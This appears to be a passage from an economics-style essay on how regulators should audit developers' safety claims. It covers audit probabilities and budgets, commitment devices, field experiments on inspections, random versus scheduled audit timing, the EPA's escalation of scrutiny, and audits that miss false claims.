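Someone with 3 keeps 0.8 by telling the truth. If they report 2, they keep 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise lose everything, so they still average 0.8. If they report 1, they keep 2 with probability 0.4 and otherwise lose everything, which also averages 0.8. The collector has to audit the lowest report most often because it would save someone with 3 who lies the most money. Nobody gains by pretending to have 3, so the collector never audits that report.

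The same reasoning applies to safety claims of different sizes. Suppose that a regulator can permit full release, which is worth 10 to a developer, or limited release, which is worth 5. The penalty for a false claim is 40 in either case, and a caught developer also forfeits the whole gain. To deter a developer that is entitled to neither, the regulator must audit claims for limited release with a probability of at least 5/45, or 0.11, and claims for full release with a probability of at least 10/50, or 0.2. If the penalty for a false claim to limited release were 20, in proportion to the gain, both thresholds would be 0.2. So bigger claims need more frequent audits only when penalties don't rise in proportion to the gain, which is likely when there is a cap on what a developer can lose.

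The refund in the second row of the table gives a person with 2 a reason not to report 1, and it means that honest people are never worse off for being audited. In theory, bonuses for honesty backfire when the inspector decides case by case, but they help a collector that has committed itself in advance. People must trust the collector to pay the refund, however. Border and Sobel show that if the collector takes everything from anyone it audits, honest or not, it can do no better than to always audit some reports and never audit others. Developers would similarly need to trust that a clean audit won't turn into a search for something else to punish.

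Most of these results assume that people care only about their average wealth. For people who dislike risk, Border and Sobel cite a 1986 paper by Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png. Such people still prefer to be audited if they have been honest, and auditing a report that nobody would want to imitate is still pointless. Border and Sobel did not know whether audit rates must still fall as reported wealth rises.

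A regulator may also have to audit after it has granted the benefit, which limits how it can punish. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) studies an extreme case in which a planner can neither fine anyone nor take back what it has given. In each of many rounds, the planner gives one item to one of several agents and tries to pick whoever values it most. It can audit the winner afterwards, but it can punish only by treating that agent worse in later rounds. Under the paper's mechanism, the expected number of audits grows at most with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from a thousand rounds to a million would only double the upper limit. That limit also grows with the cube of the number of agents, and the threat of worse treatment works only on agents that expect to take part in later rounds.

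### A fixed number of audits

A regulator that announces an audit rate of 20% commits to doing more audits if more claims arrive. Many regulators can't make that commitment because their staff is fixed. Suppose the regulator has just enough inspectors for 16 audits and chooses at random which of the safety claims it receives to audit.

If all 20 unsafe developers admit the truth, there are 80 claims and the 16 audits cover 20% of them. Ignoring the slight effect of one more claim on the audit rate, lying then has an expected payoff of zero, so no developer has a reason to change its report. If all 20 lie, there are 100 claims and the audits cover 16%. Each liar then has an expected payoff of 0.84 × 10 − 0.16 × 40 = 2 and no reason to stop. This kind of congestion, which Graetz and colleagues described, therefore makes both honesty and mass lying equilibria.

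The regulator loses 0.32 per developer if developers are honest and 3.68 under mass lying, although its inspectors do the same amount of work in both cases. Under mass lying, its audits expose an average of 3.2 false claims, and 16.8 unsafe products get through.

As the number of audits rises, more developers must lie before lying becomes profitable. With 17 audits, lying is profitable only if more than five developers lie. A rumour that others are lying could then be enough to make lying worthwhile. The table shows how the threshold changes with the number of audits.

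| Audits available | Claims audited if all 20 admit | Claims audited if all 20 lie | Lying pays if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20% | 16% | anyone else lies |
| 17 | 21.3% | 17% | more than 5 lie |
| 18 | 22.5% | 18% | more than 10 lie |
| 19 | 23.8% | 19% | more than 15 lie |
| 20 | 25% | 20% | never, but liars break even if all 20 lie |
| 21 | 26.3% | 21% | never |

With 20 audits, mass lying is no longer profitable, but 20 developers that all lied would still have no reason to stop. Making honesty the only equilibrium requires more than 20 audits, so at least 21 in practice.

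Five more audits would cost 10, or 0.10 per developer, and would protect the regulator against a loss of 3.68. It doesn't need to carry them all out. If it can do 21 audits and everyone knows this, it can keep auditing barely a fifth of the 80 honest claims and save the rest of its capacity for a year in which suspiciously many developers claim to be safe. It would still have to employ the inspectors, though, and a finance ministry may question why a quarter of them seem to be idle.

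### Designing for the worst equilibrium

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) assumes that after an authority announces its audit policy, the agents settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the authority. Much of the earlier literature assumed instead that people would be honest if honesty was an equilibrium. One of the paper's examples is Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. The agency that pays it can't check everyone's savings, so it must decide which claims to investigate.

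Each agent has a true type, such as a level of need or safety, and reports a type that may be different. Higher reports bring larger payments. The authority chooses an audit probability for every possible report, and an audit always reveals whether the report was false. The penalty for a false report depends only on the reported type and is at least as large as the payment, so nobody who was sure of being audited would lie. There are too many agents for any one of them to affect the overall pattern of reports.

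Because the penalty doesn't depend on the liar's true type, a given lie is worth the same to everyone who tells it. All liars therefore choose the most profitable lie. People tell that lie if it is worth more than their honest payment, and tell the truth if it is worth less. Das and colleagues call this a threshold structure.

Suppose the regulator that can permit full or limited release audits 16% of claims for full release and 12% of claims for limited release. A false claim to full release is then worth 0.84 × 10 − 0.16 × 40 = 2, and a false claim to limited release is worth −0.4. Developers that qualify for neither all claim full release. Those that qualify for limited release report honestly, because they get 5 by doing so and only 2 by falsely claiming full release.

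This structure makes the best policy much easier to find. The authority can choose any combination of probabilities, but the outcome depends mainly on the lowest type that tells the truth and on which report the liars choose. For each pair of type and report, the authority's payoff changes linearly as it makes lying more or less attractive, so the best policy is close to one end of the range. The algorithm tries both ends for every pair, finds the worst equilibrium for each and keeps the best result. With m types, the number of steps grows only with the square of m.

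The algorithm finds a policy as close to the best one as the authority likes, but an exact best policy may not exist. In one example from Das and colleagues, half of the agents have a low type and half a high type, and lying stops once the audit probability passes 1/4. Just above 1/4, the authority's payoff is almost 15/8. At exactly 1/4, agents are indifferent, and in the worst equilibrium they all lie, which reduces the payoff to 1/4. The authority therefore wants the lowest audit probability above 1/4, but there is no such number. Maschler avoided this problem by assuming a cooperative violator. Das and colleagues assume a hostile one, so the authority has to stay slightly above the threshold.

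The best policy doesn't always make everyone honest. In simulations with three types, when almost everyone had the highest type, the authority did best by letting the others claim it too. The same is true in the running example when less than 2% of developers are unsafe. An authority that doesn't know how common each type is can learn which policy works over many rounds, because the list of policies to try doesn't depend on those proportions. Das and colleagues prove that the authority's average shortfall per round, compared with the best fixed policy in hindsight, shrinks towards zero.

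They also consider an authority with a fixed budget that can respond to the pattern of reports. In the running example, a caught developer forfeits its gain of 10 and pays a penalty of 40, for a total loss of 50, so their formula gives a critical budget of 100 × 10/50 = 20 audits. With 20 audits or fewer, no policy can rule out mass lying. With more, the authority can announce that if it receives too many top claims, it will use every audit on them. This threat makes mass lying unprofitable, so the authority never has to carry it out.

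A regulator would also have to decide how many levels of safety to distinguish. Das and colleagues divided the same population into between 2 and 200 categories. They found that results improved quickly at first as the number of categories grew and then levelled off, so a moderate number captured most of the benefit.

Developers have no particular reason to coordinate on hurting their regulator, but mass lying in the fixed-budget example doesn't require hostility. Every unsafe developer earns 2 from it instead of 0, so unsafe developers would choose it if they could. The assumption that audits never make mistakes is harder to defend than the assumption of hostile agents, and Das and colleagues leave noisy audits to future work.

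### How a regulator can bind itself

Once everyone has reported honestly, the regulator will want to skip the audits it committed to. Border and Sobel acknowledge that their collector has reason not to audit, since it already knows the result and may have to pay a refund. They don't explain how the collector could commit itself, except to remark that the brigands might swear an oath by a god known to be vindictive or set up a bureaucracy.

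A legislature can take the decision away from the regulator by writing the number of inspections into law. Since 1977, US law has required federal inspectors to inspect every underground mine in full at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice, even if they expect to find nothing. But a law can set the number of inspections more easily than their thoroughness, and inspectors who expect to find nothing may do a quick job. If quick audits miss half of the false claims they examine, auditing 20% of claims quickly deters no better than auditing 10% thoroughly. It also matters whether the law sets a number or a percentage. A quota of 16 audits would leave the industry exposed to mass lying, but a quota of 21% of all claims would not, if the legislature also funded enough inspectors to meet it in the worst case.

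Border and Sobel's bureaucracy is a more serious idea than the vindictive god. The brigands would give their officials incentives to follow the audit schedule even when the brigands themselves would rather not. For a safety regulator, this could mean a separate body that chooses which claims to audit and doesn't pay for the audits out of its own budget. The International Testing Agency does something similar in sport. Since 2018 it has run anti-doping programmes for federations that would otherwise have to police their own athletes. The scheduling body should be judged by whether it completed the audits on its list. If its funding depended on how many false claims it exposed, it would have the same incentives as a regulator that decides case by case, and successful deterrence would reduce its funding.

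Developers also need to be able to check that the regulator is keeping its promise. They can count audits, but the count doesn't show whether the regulator chose its targets at random or avoided certain companies. Townsend's urn and the roulette wheel in von Stengel's model both solve this problem because everyone can check their probabilities. A regulator could publish a numbered list of safety claims and select from it using numbers drawn in public or taken from a random source that nobody controls. In 2003, Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities for anti-corruption audits by drawing their names alongside the national lottery, and it invited the press and political parties to watch.

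A public draw proves only that the selection was fair, so the regulator would also have to publish evidence that each audit took place. None of these devices is permanent, since a legislature can repeal a quota or cut a budget. They help by making it slow and visible for the regulator to break its commitment. Instead of quietly dropping an audit, the regulator would have to defend the decision in public, possibly just after an accident.

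### Field experiments on audit rates

Three large field experiments have tested what happens when an authority raises its audit rate. The first, reported in Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), covered 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. Before construction began, a randomly chosen group of villages learned that government auditors were certain to examine their project, compared with the usual chance of about 4%. To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads and estimated what the materials and labour should have cost. The missing expenditure was the amount the village said it had spent minus this estimate.

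The audits reduced missing expenditure substantially, by about 8 percentage points, from roughly 28% of spending to roughly 19%. But in the basic model, an audit that is sure to happen should have stopped the theft altogether. It probably didn't because the audits seldom led to serious punishment. The auditors found problems in most villages, but many were procedural, such as missing receipts, and didn't prove theft. If an official keeps what he stole and the penalty he expects after an audit is smaller than that amount, no audit rate can deter him. More of the officials' relatives also got jobs on the audited projects, so some officials may have switched to a form of corruption that was harder to punish.

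*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011) reports an experiment by Henrik Kleven and colleagues with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority first audited a random half of them thoroughly and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent some taxpayers a letter saying that they would certainly be audited, sent others a letter saying that half of the people in their group would be, and sent the rest no letter. The letters were close to announcing audit probabilities of 1 and 0.5.

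Both letters led people to report more income, and the threat of a certain audit had the larger effect. The increase came from self-reported income, because employers and banks in Denmark report most wages and interest directly to the tax authority, and people hardly ever misstated those, with or without a threat. The initial audits found that taxpayers had evaded tax on well under 1% of the income that third parties reported, but on around 40% of the income that only they knew about. Announcing audits can therefore change what people report, but third-party reporting made far more difference than either letter. Most safety claims resemble self-reported income, since usually only the developer has the test results.

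The least encouraging result comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports an experiment run with the state's environmental regulator and covering 960 industrial plants. The regulator roughly doubled inspections at a randomly selected half of the plants, and it had to assign the extra visits at random. These plants were only slightly more likely to comply with pollution standards, and the experiment did not detect a fall in their average emissions. (A separate experiment in Gujarat changed how private auditors were paid.)

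Duflo and her co-authors attribute this mainly to poor targeting. The regulator already had a good idea of which plants were the dirtiest. When it could choose which plants to inspect, it visited some of these as often as ten times a year and half of all plants less than once a year. The random visits went mostly to plants that were not extreme polluters, so they found fewer serious violations. The regulator kept its most expensive punishments, such as closing a plant, for extreme cases. A plant that moderately exceeded the limit could therefore be inspected twice as often with little added risk of a serious penalty. In the running example, this is like doubling p for developers whose F is close to zero.

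They estimate that the inspections the regulator chose for itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. The random inspections in Gujarat did worse because they ignored what the regulator knew, so this result doesn't seem to count against fixed audit rates in general. A regulator can commit to different rates for different developers, as long as the rates depend on something both sides can observe. Suppose half of the developers would gain 5 from a false claim and the other half 20, which makes their deterrence thresholds 0.11 and 0.33. A regulator that had to use the same rate for everyone would need to audit a third of the 80 honest claims, or about 27. With a separate rate for each group, it would need to audit only about 18.

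The comparison is also limited because the inspectors in Gujarat measured chimney emissions and did not check whether plants had reported them truthfully. They were trying to make plants spend money on cleaner production, and a plant that couldn't afford to might have kept polluting however often they came. A developer with an unsafe product can stop making a false claim at once, although it has to give up what it gained from the claim.

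## When to audit: random dates, fixed intervals and past results

A safety claim that was true when audited may later become false, because the developer can change its product, lose the people who ran its tests or stop paying for maintenance. The models so far dealt with one claim and at most one audit of it. A regulator that audits the same developer repeatedly also has to choose the *audit interval*, the time between two audits, and decide whether to tell the developer the dates in advance.

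US aviation rules require an aircraft to be inspected every 12 months, while American restaurant inspectors turn up at random. A restaurant that knew the date could scrub its kitchen the day before and neglect it for the rest of the year, but an inspector who comes at random may return a week after the last visit and learn nothing. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models both problems together and finds that random inspections are the cheapest way to make firms put in effort, while fixed dates are better for gathering information.

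### Incentives or information

In their model, a firm's product is either good or bad. Shocks arrive at an average rate of λ per year, and the harder the firm is working when a shock arrives, the more likely the product is to be good afterwards. The product's quality stays the same between shocks. The firm earns more when the public thinks its product is good, and it is never fined. The regulator can commit to any inspection schedule and publishes what each inspection finds.

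Work done today pays off only if the product is still good when the inspector comes. If the next inspection is t years away, the payoff shrinks by a factor of e^(−(r + λ)t). The discount rate r appears because the firm prefers money now, and λ appears because another shock may undo the work before anyone sees it. The firm keeps working as long as this factor, averaged over the possible dates of the next inspection, never falls below

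q = k(r + λ)/λ,

where k is the cost of effort relative to the extra income that a good reputation brings.

Suppose r is 0.1, k is 0.3 and there is one shock a year on average, so q is 0.33. With fixed dates, the firm is most tempted to slack right after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away. The interval T must therefore satisfy e^(−1.1T) = 0.33, which gives almost exactly one year. As the next inspection approaches, the factor rises to 1, and the surplus over the 0.33 needed to keep the firm working is wasted.

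Random inspections avoid this waste. If a visit is equally likely every day, the factor stays at 0.33. The required rate is (r + λ)q/(1 − q), or 0.54 inspections a year, an average of one every 1.8 years. The regulator gets the same effort with little more than half the inspections.

The argument for fixed dates is that they make each inspection more informative. Just after an inspection, the regulator knows the product's quality, so it would learn almost nothing from another visit. That knowledge becomes outdated as shocks change the quality. A school inspectorate that wants to help parents choose between schools should wait until its last report is out of date before inspecting again, but a random schedule would send some inspectors back before then.

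When both aims matter, the best policy can combine fixed and random timing. After each inspection, the firm gets a holiday of fixed length, during which it is not inspected. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and the others at random times, at a constant rate. With a six-month holiday in the example above, it would have to inspect 36% of firms as soon as the holiday ended and the rest at the usual rate of 0.54 a year. The share inspected immediately rises with the length of the holiday and reaches 100% at one year, when the policy becomes a fixed annual inspection.

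The firms in this model never report on themselves. Achim and Knoepfle suggest that self-reporting strengthens the case for random audits. If developers can be induced to tell the truth, their reports keep the regulator informed, and audits are needed only as an incentive for honesty. This requires developers to know whether their products are safe. If they are unsure, the regulator learns little from even an honest report, and there is again a case for regular reviews.

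### Breakdowns and breakthroughs

The best timing for audits also depends on the agent's task. Achim and Knoepfle compare their own model with one in which an agent works on a project that may end suddenly, either in a breakdown, such as a bank's default, or in a breakthrough, such as a discovery. The principal can commit to a schedule, and an audit reveals whether the agent has ever neglected the work. Random audits are best when the agent's main task is to prevent breakdowns, and fixed dates are best when it is to achieve a breakthrough.

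The difference arises because a neglected plant may fail before the auditor arrives. Suppose it has a 50% chance of failing within a year. An audit scheduled a year from now then has only a 50% chance of arriving before the failure, after which the operator has nothing left for an audit to take away. An audit next week would almost certainly arrive in time. Early audits are therefore especially valuable, and only random timing keeps an early audit possible at every moment without constant auditing.

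With research the effect is reversed. If a hard-working researcher has a 50% chance of finishing within a year, a funder that schedules an audit for the end of the year has to pay for it only half of the time, because a researcher who has finished doesn't need auditing. One who did nothing will certainly be audited. Waiting longer saves money by giving hard-working researchers more time to finish, so the funder should wait as long as it can and then audit for sure. Most safety work is closer to running the plant, which favours random dates.

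Fixed and random audits cost the same in this model if working and shirking leave the project equally likely to end early. Random audits were much cheaper in the example from Varas and colleagues because an inspection there reveals only the product's current quality, and a later shock can wipe out the effect of earlier neglect. An audit that can uncover old neglect doesn't have to come soon after it, so a regulator that requires developers to keep complete records has less need for surprise audits.

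### A regulator that cannot commit

Both of these arguments for random audits assume that the regulator will carry out the audits it planned. Achim and Knoepfle drop this assumption. A regulator that had not committed to auditing a single claim would audit it only if some developers were lying. But Achim and Knoepfle show that a regulator in a long relationship with a developer can get full honesty even if it can't commit to audits in advance, provided it audits on fixed dates.

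In the model, a developer is either in compliance with a safety standard or in breach of it. Full effort to comply costs the developer c per year. Shocks arrive at rate λ. If the developer is making full effort when a shock arrives, it is in compliance afterwards with probability α, which measures how much compliance depends on effort. If it is making no effort, it ends up in breach. With α at 0.9, a developer making full effort will still be in breach after one shock in ten on average, so a breach doesn't prove carelessness.

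The developer always knows which state it is in and reports it continuously to the regulator. The regulator can't see effort, and it can check the state only by paying for an audit. It can also impose fines, but the developer can leave the industry and lose an amount B, so no threat can make it lose more than B. If the developer stops making an effort or leaves, the regulator loses more than the cost of all the audits it would have needed.

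In the best equilibrium for the regulator, the developer makes full effort and reports every breach at once. While the developer reports compliance, it pays nothing, and the regulator audits it whenever a fixed time T has passed since the last audit or breach. When it first admits a breach, it pays a lump sum that is larger the more time has passed since the last audit or breach. It then pays a steady fine for as long as it reports being in breach. The regulator doesn't audit during this period because a developer wouldn't falsely admit a breach. If an audit exposes a false report, the developer loses as much as the limit B allows.

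The lump sum has to grow because a breach may cure itself. A developer that falls into breach long before the next audit might keep quiet and hope that another shock will restore compliance in time. The rising charge means that waiting makes an eventual confession more expensive. (This is a reduction for early disclosure, a kind of leniency that has its own literature.)

The regulator knows that each audit will find nothing wrong, but carries it out because the developer expects it that day. If no auditor appears, the developer concludes that the regulator has stopped watching, so it stops making an effort. This leaves the regulator far worse off than carrying out the audit would have.

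This threat works poorly with random dates. If the audit might come on any day, a day without one doesn't show that the regulator is stalling, so it can keep putting the audit off. Getting it to audit at random would require some other punishment for delay, such as having to pay for more audits later. Achim and Knoepfle prove that these punishments cancel any saving from random dates. A regulator that is willing to audit on several different dates must expect the same total cost from each, so it could pick one, announce it and do just as well.

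The theorem describes the best equilibrium for the regulator, but a real industry may not reach it. The threat of collapse keeps the regulator honest, but the two sides can also end up in that collapse. Once developers believe that nobody is watching, the regulator may have to audit heavily for some time to convince them otherwise.

### Calculating the audit interval

The interval T is the largest solution of

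(B − c/r)(1 − e^(−rT))λα − ce^(λT)(e^(rT) − α) + c(1 − α) = 0.

The equation comes from tracking, between audits, how much a developer expects to lose over the rest of the relationship if it is in compliance and if it has just fallen into breach. The gap between these two expected losses must be at least c/(λα), or effort isn't worthwhile. To stop the developer from delaying a confession, the gap must also grow at the rate r + λ between audits. It can't grow forever, because no developer can lose more than B. The regulator therefore audits when the expected loss from a breach reaches B, and the gap returns to its starting value.

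Take a discount rate of 0.1, an effort cost of 1 a year, a responsiveness of 0.9 and a maximum loss of 30. With one shock a year, B − c/r is 20 and λα is 0.9, so the equation becomes

18(1 − e^(−0.1T)) − e^T(e^(0.1T) − 0.9) + 0.1 = 0.

The left side is 0.22 at T = 2.3 and −0.15 at T = 2.4, and it crosses zero at about 2.36, so the regulator should audit about every 2.4 years. Over that time, the gap between the two expected losses grows from 1.1 to 14.9. A developer in breach pays 1.6 a year until it recovers. The lump sum for admitting the breach is close to zero just after an audit, 2.5 after one year, 9.2 after two and 13.8 just before the next audit.

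With four shocks a year, the first coefficient rises from 18 to 72 and e^T becomes e^(4T). The solution is then T = 0.87, or one audit about every ten months.

Achim and Knoepfle found that a less stable product doesn't always need more frequent audits. Effort can change the outcome only when a shock occurs. When shocks are very rare, a developer that starts working today may wait years for any benefit, so it needs frequent audits to stay motivated. With these numbers, if there is less than one shock every 17 years, no audit schedule can make effort worthwhile. As shocks become more common, the interval between audits first lengthens, then shrinks because a developer's state today becomes a weaker predictor of its state at the next audit.

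The table shows the interval for several shock rates. The last column gives the average gap between audits for a regulator that can commit to random dates. Both columns count only the time in which the developer reports being in compliance.

| Shocks per year | Fixed interval, no commitment | Average gap between random audits, with commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 years | 3.5 years |
| 0.25 | 3.9 years | 9.3 years |
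| 1 | 2.4 years | 14.5 years |
| 4 | 0.87 years | 16.3 years |
| 12 | 0.33 years | 16.8 years |

### What commitment to random audits saves

The random rate is easier to derive than the fixed interval. The developer pays no lump sum, only a steady fine for as long as it admits a breach. For effort to be worthwhile, the fine must be c(r + λ)/(λα) per year, which is 1.22 when there is one shock a year. With this fine, a developer in breach expects to lose 12.2 over the rest of the relationship if it is honest. If an audit catches it lying, it loses 30, which is 17.8 more. Hiding the breach saves it 1.22 a year in fines, so the regulator can cancel out the saving by auditing at a rate of 1.22/17.8 = 0.069 a year, or once every 14.5 years on average.

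This is the deterrence threshold again, with a flow of savings in place of a one-time gain. In general, with B₀ = c(r + λ)/(λαr) for the smallest maximum loss that could ever motivate effort, the audit rate is

rB₀/(B − B₀).

The advantage over fixed dates is somewhat smaller than it appears in the table, because a breach restarts the interval, so some scheduled audits never happen. A regulator with a 2.4-year interval carries out one audit for every 2.7 years of reported compliance. That is still more than five times as often as the regulator that can commit, and with four shocks a year it is about 16 times as often.

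Random audits do better for two reasons. An audit could come at any time, so a developer in breach can't count on recovering before the auditor arrives. Random audits also make the lump sums unnecessary. Under fixed dates, an honest developer that has just passed an audit expects to lose 15.1 from then on, because it will sometimes fall into breach and have to pay. Under random audits it expects to lose only 11.1. Since a developer can't lose more than 30 in total, reducing the expected loss for honesty lets the regulator threaten liars with a larger additional loss.

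Achim and Knoepfle claim only that this is the best random scheme among those whose rates stay constant over time. But one audit every 14.5 years deters a developer only if, as the model assumes, it takes remote risks seriously, believes that the full loss of 30 will follow and can't fool the auditor.

The gap is large enough to make the commitment devices described earlier worth some effort. A regulator that oversees many developers may not need a binding promise. With 100 independent developers, the 14.5-year average comes to about seven audits a year. No single developer can tell whether the regulator has skipped it, but if the regulator publishes its audits, all of them can see whether about seven took place. Varas and colleagues suggest the same method for their random policy.

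### Cheating between known dates

Fixed audit dates work for Achim and Knoepfle's regulator because a breach tends to last. A developer that neglects its duties in March will often still be in breach when the auditor comes in June. But if a developer can misbehave one day and leave no trace the next, it can use a published schedule to comply only when an audit is due.

For example, many of the monitors that measure particles in American air have operated only one day in six, on a schedule that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes in advance. Eric Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) used satellite images to show that the air over monitored areas was dirtier on unmonitored days. The average difference was less than 2%, but it was larger when an area was in danger of breaking federal limits. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, so local governments seem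 to have helped produce the good readings. Wind clears the air within days, so a monitor that runs every sixth day can't detect what was emitted the day before.

*A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies a similar problem in reports about AI systems. Its example is content moderation, on which the EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to report every six months. In the paper's simulation, a firm publishes a score in each of twelve rounds. An auditor can check some of the rounds but learns nothing about the others by doing so. The firm can choose when to be honest and how many people the score covers.

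A firm that always inflated its score by five percentage points was caught at the first audit, but a firm that knew the audit dates was never caught, because it reported honestly in the audited rounds and inflated its score in all the others. This happened under all five audit policies that Burnat and Davidson tried. One policy chose its four rounds at random, but the randomness didn't help because the firm could see the choice in advance. Burnat and Davidson expect that this strategy would fail if the auditor kept the choice secret, though they didn't simulate this.

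Auditing every round would stop this kind of cheating, but the firm could still cheat by shrinking its sample. The auditor has to allow for chance variation, which is greater in small samples. When the true score is around 50%, the auditor would tolerate an error of about 3 points in a sample of 1,000 people and nearly 10 points in a sample of 100. A firm that cut its sample from 1,000 to 100 could therefore add its five points in every round and pass every audit. The published record would also omit any effects of the system on the people left out of the sample.

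Burnat and Davidson tested a remedy for each problem. Rejecting any report based on fewer than 500 people exposed the small-sample trick at the first audit, although it would also flag an honest firm with few users. Auditing every round after the first suspicious result halved the harm in unaudited rounds from a firm that inflated all its scores. It did nothing against the firm that knew the audit dates, because that firm never produced a suspicious result. The simulated firms follow fixed scripts and face no penalties, so the results show which tricks are possible, not how often a real firm would use them. Regardless of these details, if an audit covers only the current report, the developer must not know in advance which report will be audited.

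Evidence from real random inspections is more encouraging, but narrower in scope. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) studied workplace safety inspections in California, where the state agency chose some of its targets at random from lists of dangerous workplaces. They compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Relative to the comparison group, injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. They found no sign that the inspections led to job losses.

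Varas and colleagues cite this study as evidence that random inspections give firms an incentive to behave. The study shows that a visit makes a workplace safer, but it doesn't measure any effect the threat of inspection had already had, because both groups had faced the same chance of a visit beforehand. It also can't show whether surprise mattered, because no workplace in the study was inspected on an announced date.

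### Auditing by past record

A regulator that sees the same developers repeatedly can also use past results to decide which ones to audit more often. The theory began as an attempt to explain why American firms in the 1980s seemed to obey pollution rules much of the time, although the EPA rarely pursued the violations it found and the expected penalty was small compared with the cost of compliance. Winston Harrington proposed an explanation in 1988, and *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) sets out his model and improves on it.

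Harrington divided firms into two groups. The regulator rarely inspects firms in the first group and doesn't fine them. It inspects firms in the second, the target group, more often and imposes the largest fine it can. A firm that fails an inspection in the first group moves to the target group. It can leave only by passing an inspection there, and even then the regulator releases it only some of the time.

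In the target group, a firm that complies avoids the fine and also earns a chance to return to the first group, where it can go back to breaking the rules. Because of that chance, the firm may comply even when compliance costs more than the expected fine. The model therefore explains why firms comply part of the time.

Suppose that compliance costs a firm 1 per period, the largest fine is 2, and a payoff next period is worth 0.9 of the same payoff now. Without targeting, the regulator must inspect a firm with probability 0.5 to make it comply. If it wants half of its 100 firms to comply at any time, it needs 25 inspections per period. With Harrington's two groups, it needs only about 21.5. It inspects firms in the first group with probability 0.065 and firms in the target group with probability 0.365, and returns 18% of the target firms that pass inspection to the first group.

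Friesen found that the regulator can do better by moving firms from the first group into the target group at random, without inspecting them, and releasing every target firm that passes an inspection. In the example, the number of inspections drops to 14.5. The scheme needs fewer inspections because those in Harrington's first group only served to decide which firms moved, and a random draw can do that instead. Friesen's scheme is infeasible when compliance is so expensive, or the desired compliance rate so high, that it would need an inspection probability above 1.

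Both schemes have a limitation that matters more for safety claims than for routine pollution. Friesen shows that targeting gives the regulator no advantage if it wants every firm to comply all the time. A firm that always complies loses nothing by being in the target group, so the threat of being moved there can't influence it. The regulator then has to inspect every firm with the ordinary threshold probability of 0.5.

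Other economists have questioned the model's assumptions and its fit to behaviour. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, pointed out that Harrington's results assume that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. The results may not hold when the regulator doesn't know those costs. In the laboratory experiment reported in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan 2006), people playing the part of firms changed their compliance less sharply than the model predicts. The paper attributes this to limited rationality. *Regulatory dealing* (Heyes and Rickman 1999) explains the original puzzle without target groups, by suggesting that the EPA may overlook violations in one place in return for better compliance in another.

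### The EPA's high-priority violators

Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA classifies plants by their record as compliant, regular violators or high-priority violators, and inspections and fines increase from each class to the next. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates the effects of this escalation.

They describe a Texas oil refinery that had only minor violations until 2011, when someone closed a valve that should have stayed open. The resulting leak released benzene, and the plant became a high-priority violator. When it had a minor release in 2012, similar to its earlier ones, the fine was twice as large. The extra scrutiny ended in 2013, after the plant had made two investments in pollution control.

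The study covers almost all plants in the most polluting industries from 2007 to 2013. The timing of a plant's investments shows how much it will pay to avoid fines, inspections and high-priority status. In the working-paper version, Blundell and colleagues estimate that a typical investment costs a plant as much as a $480,000 fine. They also estimate that high-priority status costs it as much as a $10,900 fine each quarter, on top of the fines it pays, possibly because the status damages its reputation.

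They then used the model to simulate a system without escalation, in which all violators face the same fines. If total fines stayed at their actual level, pollution damage would rise by 164%. According to the working paper, there would also be almost 23 times as many plants in high-priority status, and more than twice as many inspections would be needed. To keep the damage constant instead, the EPA would have to collect 519% more in fines. Making the actual escalation steeper would have had little further effect.

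Escalation helps because the EPA doesn't know how much it would cost each plant to clean up. A large fine for every first violation would hit plants that were about to fix the problem anyway. Under escalation, these plants invest in cleaning up and avoid the largest fines, which fall on plants that don't. Much of the deterrence comes from the threat of these fines, so the agency seldom has to impose them.

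These figures come from model simulations, not an experiment. The simulations hold the regulator's rules fixed, so they don't account for how the EPA might want to change its behaviour once the plants had changed theirs. The plants were also deciding when to buy equipment, which is slower and more expensive than deciding whether to report truthfully.

However, the cost of high-priority status weakens Friesen's conclusion that targeting can't help to achieve full compliance. She assumed that an obedient firm loses nothing in the target group, but if it does, even a firm that always complies will want to stay out. Suppose that, in the example above, a firm loses 0.5 for each period it spends in the target group. The regulator inspects that group with a probability of 0.5, releases every firm that passes, and can now fine violators in both groups. A violator outside the target group then risks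 the fine of 2 and about 0.8 in further losses from being moved into it, so inspecting firms outside the target group with a probability of 0.36 is enough to keep everyone in compliance. The target group stays empty, and the regulator needs 36 inspections per period instead of 50.

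## Audits that can miss a false claim

In the models so far, the detection rate d was 1, so an audit always exposed a false claim. Real auditors overlook evidence, run out of time or accept a plausible explanation. When d is below 1, a liar comes to grief only if the regulator audits its claim and the audit also works, which happens with probability pd. The deterrence threshold therefore applies to pd instead of p:

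pd = G/(G + F) = 0.2.

If audits expose 80% of the false claims they examine, the regulator needs an audit probability of 0.25 to deter lying. If they expose half, it needs 0.4. If they expose 20%, it has to audit every claim, and below that no audit frequency deters lying. When a caught developer keeps its gain, pd must reach G/F = 0.25, so audits must expose at least 25% of the false claims they examine.

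A regulator that has committed to an audit rate can make up for weaker audits by doing more of them. At a detection rate of 0.8, it audits 20 of the 80 honest claims instead of 16, and its loss rises from 0.32 to 0.40 per developer.

A regulator that decides case by case can't compensate in this way, because weaker detection also makes each audit less worth paying for. Auditing a false claim now saves only dL on average, so the regulator is indifferent when the fraction of false claims is

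μ = c/(dL).

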